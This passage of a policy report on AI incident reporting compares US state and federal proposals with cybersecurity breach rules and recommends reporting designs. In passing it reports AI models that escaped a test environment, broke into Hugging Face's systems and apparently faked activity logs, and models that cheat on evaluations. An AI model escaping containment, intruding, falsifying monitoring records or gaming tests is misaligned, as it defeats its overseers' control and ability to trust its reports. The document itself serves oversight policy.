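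The objection is much stronger for monitoring than for reporting. OpenAI says its new safeguards need a lot of engineering work and computing power, which a smaller developer might struggle to pay for. A report of a few sentences costs almost nothing by comparison, and SB 53 applies only to companies that train models on a very large scale.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. An evaluator inside a laboratory could learn of incidents without waiting for the company to decide that they met a legal definition. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". OpenAI's request had raised the same suspicion.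 The duties Amodei proposed would, however, also bind Anthropic.

### Has the law changed?

As of December 7, 2026, California had not changed its reporting duty, and Congress had not created a general one for AI developers. The reporting duties that start in New York and, apparently, Illinois in January 2027 use the same four categories, so a similar incident would raise the same doubts under them.

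California's attorney general is investigating the hack, according to Mission Local. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic under its consumer protection powers. In August, the attorneys general of fifteen other states, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve its records (MLex, 2026).

In September, Newsom responded to the incidents with an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also told agencies to speed up carrying out two recently signed laws on the independent assessment of AI systems. As Newsom's office describes them, those laws concern who may audit or verify AI systems and do not change which incidents developers must report.

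The recommendations that followed on November 18 include expanded incident reporting, independent testing and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement gives no new definition of a reportable incident. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

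Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a more specific proposal, AB 1, on December 7. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. Developers would have 24 hours to report instead of 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, as Amodei had proposed in general terms, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to disclose information about an incident. AB 1 would also define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research, regardless of its revenue, so the bill's strictest duties could apply to a well-funded laboratory with hardly any customers.

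## What does the cybersecurity record predict for AI incident reporting?

Cybersecurity is a close precedent for AI incident reporting, but only some of its lessons apply. In both fields, companies learn of incidents before the government does and have reasons to keep quiet. But AI reporting involves far fewer companies, and the company that reports an incident may have caused it.

### How similar are the two fields?

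Governments often learn of cybersecurity and AI incidents only because a company decides to disclose them. The federal government learned of the SolarWinds campaign largely from FireEye, and California learned of the 2026 AI incidents from voluntary disclosures. AI developers' commitments to report incidents are uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of its response plans for AI safety incidents, but finds no information about a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind.

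Companies in both fields also worry that their reports will be used as evidence against them, and they face overlapping laws. Large AI developers will soon have to report to three states and the European Union, and two bills in Congress would add a federal duty. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* describes Rep. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers seven days to report. The FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, grew out of their broader June draft. It would give developers 72 hours, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

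The most obvious difference is that far fewer companies would report AI incidents. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, while CISA's proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations. An agency could read every report from five companies and call them with questions, so industry's complaints about total cost and excessive paperwork are weaker for AI. But a few companies can still have many incidents. Arnold and Llerena cite the research group METR's finding that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. A duty to report every such attempt could overwhelm an agency.

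Most companies that report cyberattacks are victims, and their associations can argue that publicity punishes them for someone else's crime. An AI developer could make the same argument if a spy stole its model, but not if its own model broke into another company. The developer would also have more to fear from a lawsuit in that case. But the company that was broken into can speak up, as Hugging Face did, so regulators may not have to rely on the developer.

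Near misses are also more valuable in AI than in cybersecurity. Security analysts can study many serious attacks, but there is no record of an AI accident on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic, so AI researchers have to learn from smaller failures that might have led to one.

AI also changes quickly, so definitions go out of date sooner. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classification created before the transformer, the design behind most current language models. That classification would now put most incidents under "other".

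Finally, some leading AI companies have asked for regulation. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", under which Congress would adopt the core of the three state laws and then preempt them. The financial associations have never offered the SEC anything similar for Item 1.05. But a company that asks for a rule can also influence what the rule covers. In its proposal, OpenAI called for reports of incidents "involving deployed models", which might have excluded the Hugging Face incident because it happened during internal testing. OpenAI did not ask California to cover training and testing until August, after that incident.

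### Six predictions

The six predictions below are inferences from the cybersecurity record, not published forecasts. The percentages are judgments rather than calculations.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will resist confidential reporting less than public disclosure | 85% | The main technology associations accept a duty to publish individual incident reports but fight a confidential duty with similar coverage |
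| American laws will keep requiring harm for most reports until a publicized incident leads legislators to widen them | 70% | No American law requires developers to report model theft or loss of control that injured nobody |
| Disputes will move from statutes to definitions and forms | 70% | No American agency has asked for public comments on which AI incidents count or what a report must contain |
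| Calls for a federal standard will delay state rules more often than replace them | 50% | Federal law displaces the three states' reporting duties, or no state postpones or drops such a duty because it expects a federal one |
| States that copy a definition will copy its gaps | 80% | Every state with an AI reporting law covers model theft and loss of control without injury |
| Reports will stay hard to compare without a common form | 85% | Researchers can compare the causes of most reported incidents across two jurisdictions that have no common form |

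### Confidential and public reports

Bank groups said in 2021 that they could accept a duty to report incidents to the government on the right terms. They have since asked CISA to narrow its confidential reporting rule, but they want the SEC to repeal its public disclosure rule. California's AI law followed the confidential model, and the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal where developers and the public can report in confidence. CalChamber's coalition mostly contested the law's definitions, deadline and penalties.

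This is only indirect evidence, because none of the three states tried to make developers publish individual reports. Developers also published far more about the 2026 incidents than California's law would have required them to report.

The prediction could fail if the agencies that receive confidential reports gain much more power. Governor Newsom's November recommendations would let California order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. A developer might then prefer publishing its own carefully worded account to sending a private report to an agency that could halt its work.

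### Harm thresholds and publicized incidents

The cybersecurity record supports the first half of this prediction better than the second. Bank regulators narrowed their definition to actual harm, and CISA proposed to cover only incidents that had already had a serious effect. But well-known attacks did more to get rules passed than to widen them. In 2013, without a comparable scandal, HHS replaced its harm test with a stricter one after senior House members had objected to the original.

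The evidence from AI is stronger. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has asked California to widen its law, Newsom's advisers have recommended expanded reporting, and Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan has introduced AB 1. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. In a statement from Lori Trahan's office, Rep. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, called that week's escape from a developer's test environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

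However, the incident probably didn't produce the bill's definition. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, includes the definition and is dated July 21, the day OpenAI took responsibility, so the sponsors had probably settled on it before they knew the facts. If Congress passes the bill, the prediction will be right about the wider duty but may be wrong about its cause.

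If the prediction fails, it will most likely be because legislators lost interest before acting. Further incidents might keep pressure on legislators, or become so common that the public stops noticing.

### From statutes to definitions

Congress settled CIRCIA's deadlines in 2022, but companies and CISA are still arguing over which incidents count. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, expects a similar dispute over AI, and warns that a fight over what counts as a critical safety incident, or as dangerous behavior by a model, could last for years.

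Both federal bills would leave room for such a fight. Moran's bill would have the Commerce Department set reporting thresholds in consultation with AI developers and other experts. The FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident itself but would let a new under secretary of commerce write rules to carry out the act. New York's AI office can already write regulations.

California and Illinois make this prediction less certain because their definitions are in the statutes, so anyone who wants to change them has to go back to the legislature, as Bauer-Kahan has done. Officials can also settle a definition without public argument. California's emergency office decided that the Hugging Face incident fell below the law's threshold, but it did not explain how it treated the deception category.

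### Federal standards and state rules

Congress debated national breach bills for years without replacing the state laws. Dozens of states passed breach laws during that time, with little sign that the debate slowed them down. The cybersecurity record therefore suggests that Congress is unlikely to replace state laws on AI incident reporting, and it gives little reason to expect states to wait for Congress to act.

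So far, the states have not waited for a federal law on AI either. California, New York and Illinois passed their laws after the House voted for a moratorium, and New York and Illinois went ahead despite President Trump's executive order. Other states may be more cautious if a federal law looks likely, since they would have to pay to set up reporting systems they might soon have to abandon.

Congress may also have a better chance of replacing these laws than it had with breach notification, because a law covering about five developers doesn't need to settle a dispute like the one between banks and retailers. Jay Obernolte's office says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026) that the bill would create a uniform national standard. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the sponsors' summary of the bill lists the laws of all three states among those it would displace.

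But preemption still divides the bill's potential supporters. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation calls preemption controversial and objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

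PYMNTS reports that Moran thinks a separate bill on incident reporting could attract more support from both parties. The history of breach legislation supports him, because Congress passed narrow laws on veterans' and health records while the general bills failed. These arguments conflict, so the confidence level is only 50 percent.

### Copied gaps

California took more than thirteen years to fix a drafting mistake in the encryption exemption of its early breach law, and other states had the same gap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites Aniket Kesari's finding that companies in states with this gap did not report breaches in which thieves took both the encrypted data and the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed the gap.

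New York and Illinois copied California's definition of an AI incident, including its gap for model theft that injures nobody.

States can copy corrections to each other's laws, so if California passes AB 1, New York and Illinois could adopt its wording within a year or two. Because there are so few laws to amend, the gap could close much faster than the one for encrypted data. But all three legislatures would have to act by the end of 2028, and any new state that copied the old definition would have to correct it too.

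### Comparable data

State breach notices and the first year of DORA reports suggest that companies describe similar incidents differently when they have no common form, and sometimes even when they do. AI reporting has the same problem. Sidhu and colleagues compared templates and frameworks from the European Commission, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and found that each calls for different technical details. The Commission's form has a field for an incident's "end date" but doesn't define the term, so one company could give the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped.

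Khan adds that the state laws, the EU code and developers' voluntary commitments don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. International standards may eventually help. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects public accounts of AI failures, the OECD framework led to work on incident standards at the European standards body ETSI and the international standards body ISO.

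The small number of developers is the best reason to doubt this prediction. If they send only a few reports a year, an official could call each company for the missing facts. The three states also ask for nearly the same information. But none of them asks for the cause of an incident, so researchers may get similar reports and still not learn what went wrong.

### How other researchers use the comparison

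Khan comes closest to forecasting a dispute like the one over CIRCIA. Other researchers mostly use analogies to recommend how reporting should work.

Wei and Heim studied nine industries, including cybersecurity, nuclear power, aviation and health care, and found that vague thresholds help companies avoid their duties. For example, carmakers told American regulators that certain defects were unrelated to safety, and one of them later recalled cars for the same problems. This supports the prediction that companies will contest definitions, though the carmakers did so during investigations rather than in comments on a rule.

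*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and biological research that could be used to make weapons. On that basis, it proposes compulsory reporting to counter threats to national security. If legislators accept this comparison, they may require much more than the history of breach notification suggests.

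The Federation of American Scientists proposes a voluntary national hub instead, modeled partly on existing systems in cybersecurity and aviation. Companies would probably accept this more readily, but CSET found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents.

### What aviation suggests about near misses

Aviation has one of the best records of learning from near misses. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the system and removes the names of the people who report. With some exceptions, the airlines' regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can't use the reports to punish anyone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites this system and CIRCIA as examples of government reporting.

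Aviation also has specialists who investigate accidents. AI mostly lacks them, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases have no comparable investigators. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to bring two aviation principles into the EU's AI Act: separating reports from liability and creating independent investigative bodies.

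Aviation's success is hard to copy. Only 23 of 800 American railroad companies joined a similar program, even though NASA ran it too. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because the developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. The FAA also runs another reporting program with labor unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

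A voluntary program for AI companies is a poor substitute for a legal duty to report incidents. Regulators would need to persuade only about five companies to join, but a single refusal could leave out a large part of the industry. Removing company names from reports would also do little to protect the companies when readers could guess which of the five had sent each one.

An aviation-style system might work better for developers' employees. An engineer who sees a model escape from a test is in much the same position as a pilot who reports a near collision. California's portal could work this way, since it takes confidential reports from the public and state law protects some whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar channel but, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, would not protect employees who use it.

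### A short first notice and a fuller report

Developers should send a short notice within about 72 hours and explain the cause later. The first notice could name the models involved, say whether the incident is continuing and give a contact. Wei and Heim suggest a similar system for severe incidents, so that officials can decide whether to respond while the company investigates.

The Hugging Face incident shows why the second report matters. Evidence of faked activity logs became public five weeks after OpenAI took responsibility, too late for a single report due after 15 days but in time for a final report due after 60 days.

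Agencies would have to follow up when reports are late, as European supervisors now do under DORA. Developers would probably object that an early notice could be wrong and that plaintiffs might use it against them. A law could address both concerns by letting developers mark facts as uncertain and by keeping the notice itself out of court, as CIRCIA partly does. The law should not protect the underlying facts, or a developer could keep evidence of its misconduct out of court by reporting it.

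### Reporting near misses

A harm threshold for reporting could exclude most of the incidents regulators might learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. The proportions may differ for AI, but the 2026 incidents revealed serious failures even though nobody was injured.

The main cost would be sorting the reports, because models misbehave in minor ways all the time. Legislators could limit prompt reports to a few kinds of event:

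- A model escapes from its test environment.
- A model enters another organization's systems without permission.
- A model disables or falsifies the records that its developer uses to monitor it.
- Someone steals a model's weights.

Companies could report the number of less serious events in a periodic summary. Large developers in California already send the state regular summaries of their internal risk assessments, so they could add these counts there without a new reporting system.

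Developers would probably complain about trivial reports, as banks did. They could also argue that the reporting duty would make the companies that search hardest for problems look the most dangerous. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymize some reports to reduce this effect. That would help more with routine summaries than with major incidents, since readers could easily identify a company from the details of a major one.

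Minimum standards for monitoring would help too, because a company can't report incidents it doesn't detect. Automated monitoring alone is not enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

### Fixed fields

Every report should cover the same few points. The final version should give the date, the model, the cause, the safeguard that failed, how the company discovered the incident, who was affected, and whether the model was public or still in internal use. CSET has drawn on reporting in transportation, health care and cybersecurity to propose standard components that cover the type of incident, the harm, technical data and the people affected.

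Sidhu and colleagues discuss asking companies to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. This is an easy way to keep readers from mistaking a guess for a fact. Each field also needs a clear definition.

Agencies would have to agree on the form's fields and keep them current. A fixed list may not fit a new kind of failure, so the form would need space for the company to describe the incident in its own words. Developers would probably object most to describing failed safeguards, because a leak could help attackers and competitors. Agencies could ask for that information in the final report and store it separately from the basic facts.

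### One report for several governments

A developer should be able to write one report and send it to every government that needs it. New York has already taken a step toward this by requiring developers to send it copies of their federal reports.

A central AI reporting office could also forward each report to the agencies responsible. Wei and Heim describe how the Coast Guard's National Response Center does this for reports of pollution, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea. Governments would have to pay for secure connections and agree on who may read which reports. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict the sharing of information from companies' internal risk assessments, so states might have to amend those laws.

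Developers would welcome writing only one report, but they might object that more recipients make leaks more likely. They might also prefer that Congress preempt the state duties altogether. Khan warns that Congress could preempt state laws before a federal system works, leaving no usable rule in the meantime. Legislators could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until a federal agency receives reports covering at least the same incidents and sends copies to the state.

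### Updating the definition

Because AI changes quickly, an agency should be able to add new kinds of incident without waiting for a new statute. Arnold and Llerena recommend narrow rulemaking power for this purpose. They point out that some events may become less important to report once experts understand them, so the agency should also be able to remove categories.

This power would have drawbacks. CIRCIA shows how long a rulemaking can take, and every revision makes new data harder to compare with old. The agency would also have to listen to companies that know far more about the technology than it does. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party.

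Developers would probably say they can't plan around a definition that keeps changing. If the agency added something they disliked, they could also argue that it had exceeded its authority, as the telecom associations are doing over the FCC's breach rule. The statute should therefore name the incidents that developers must always report, including model theft and loss of control, and say what kinds of risk the agency may add. The agency could then narrow or remove its own additions, but it could not remove the incidents named in the statute.
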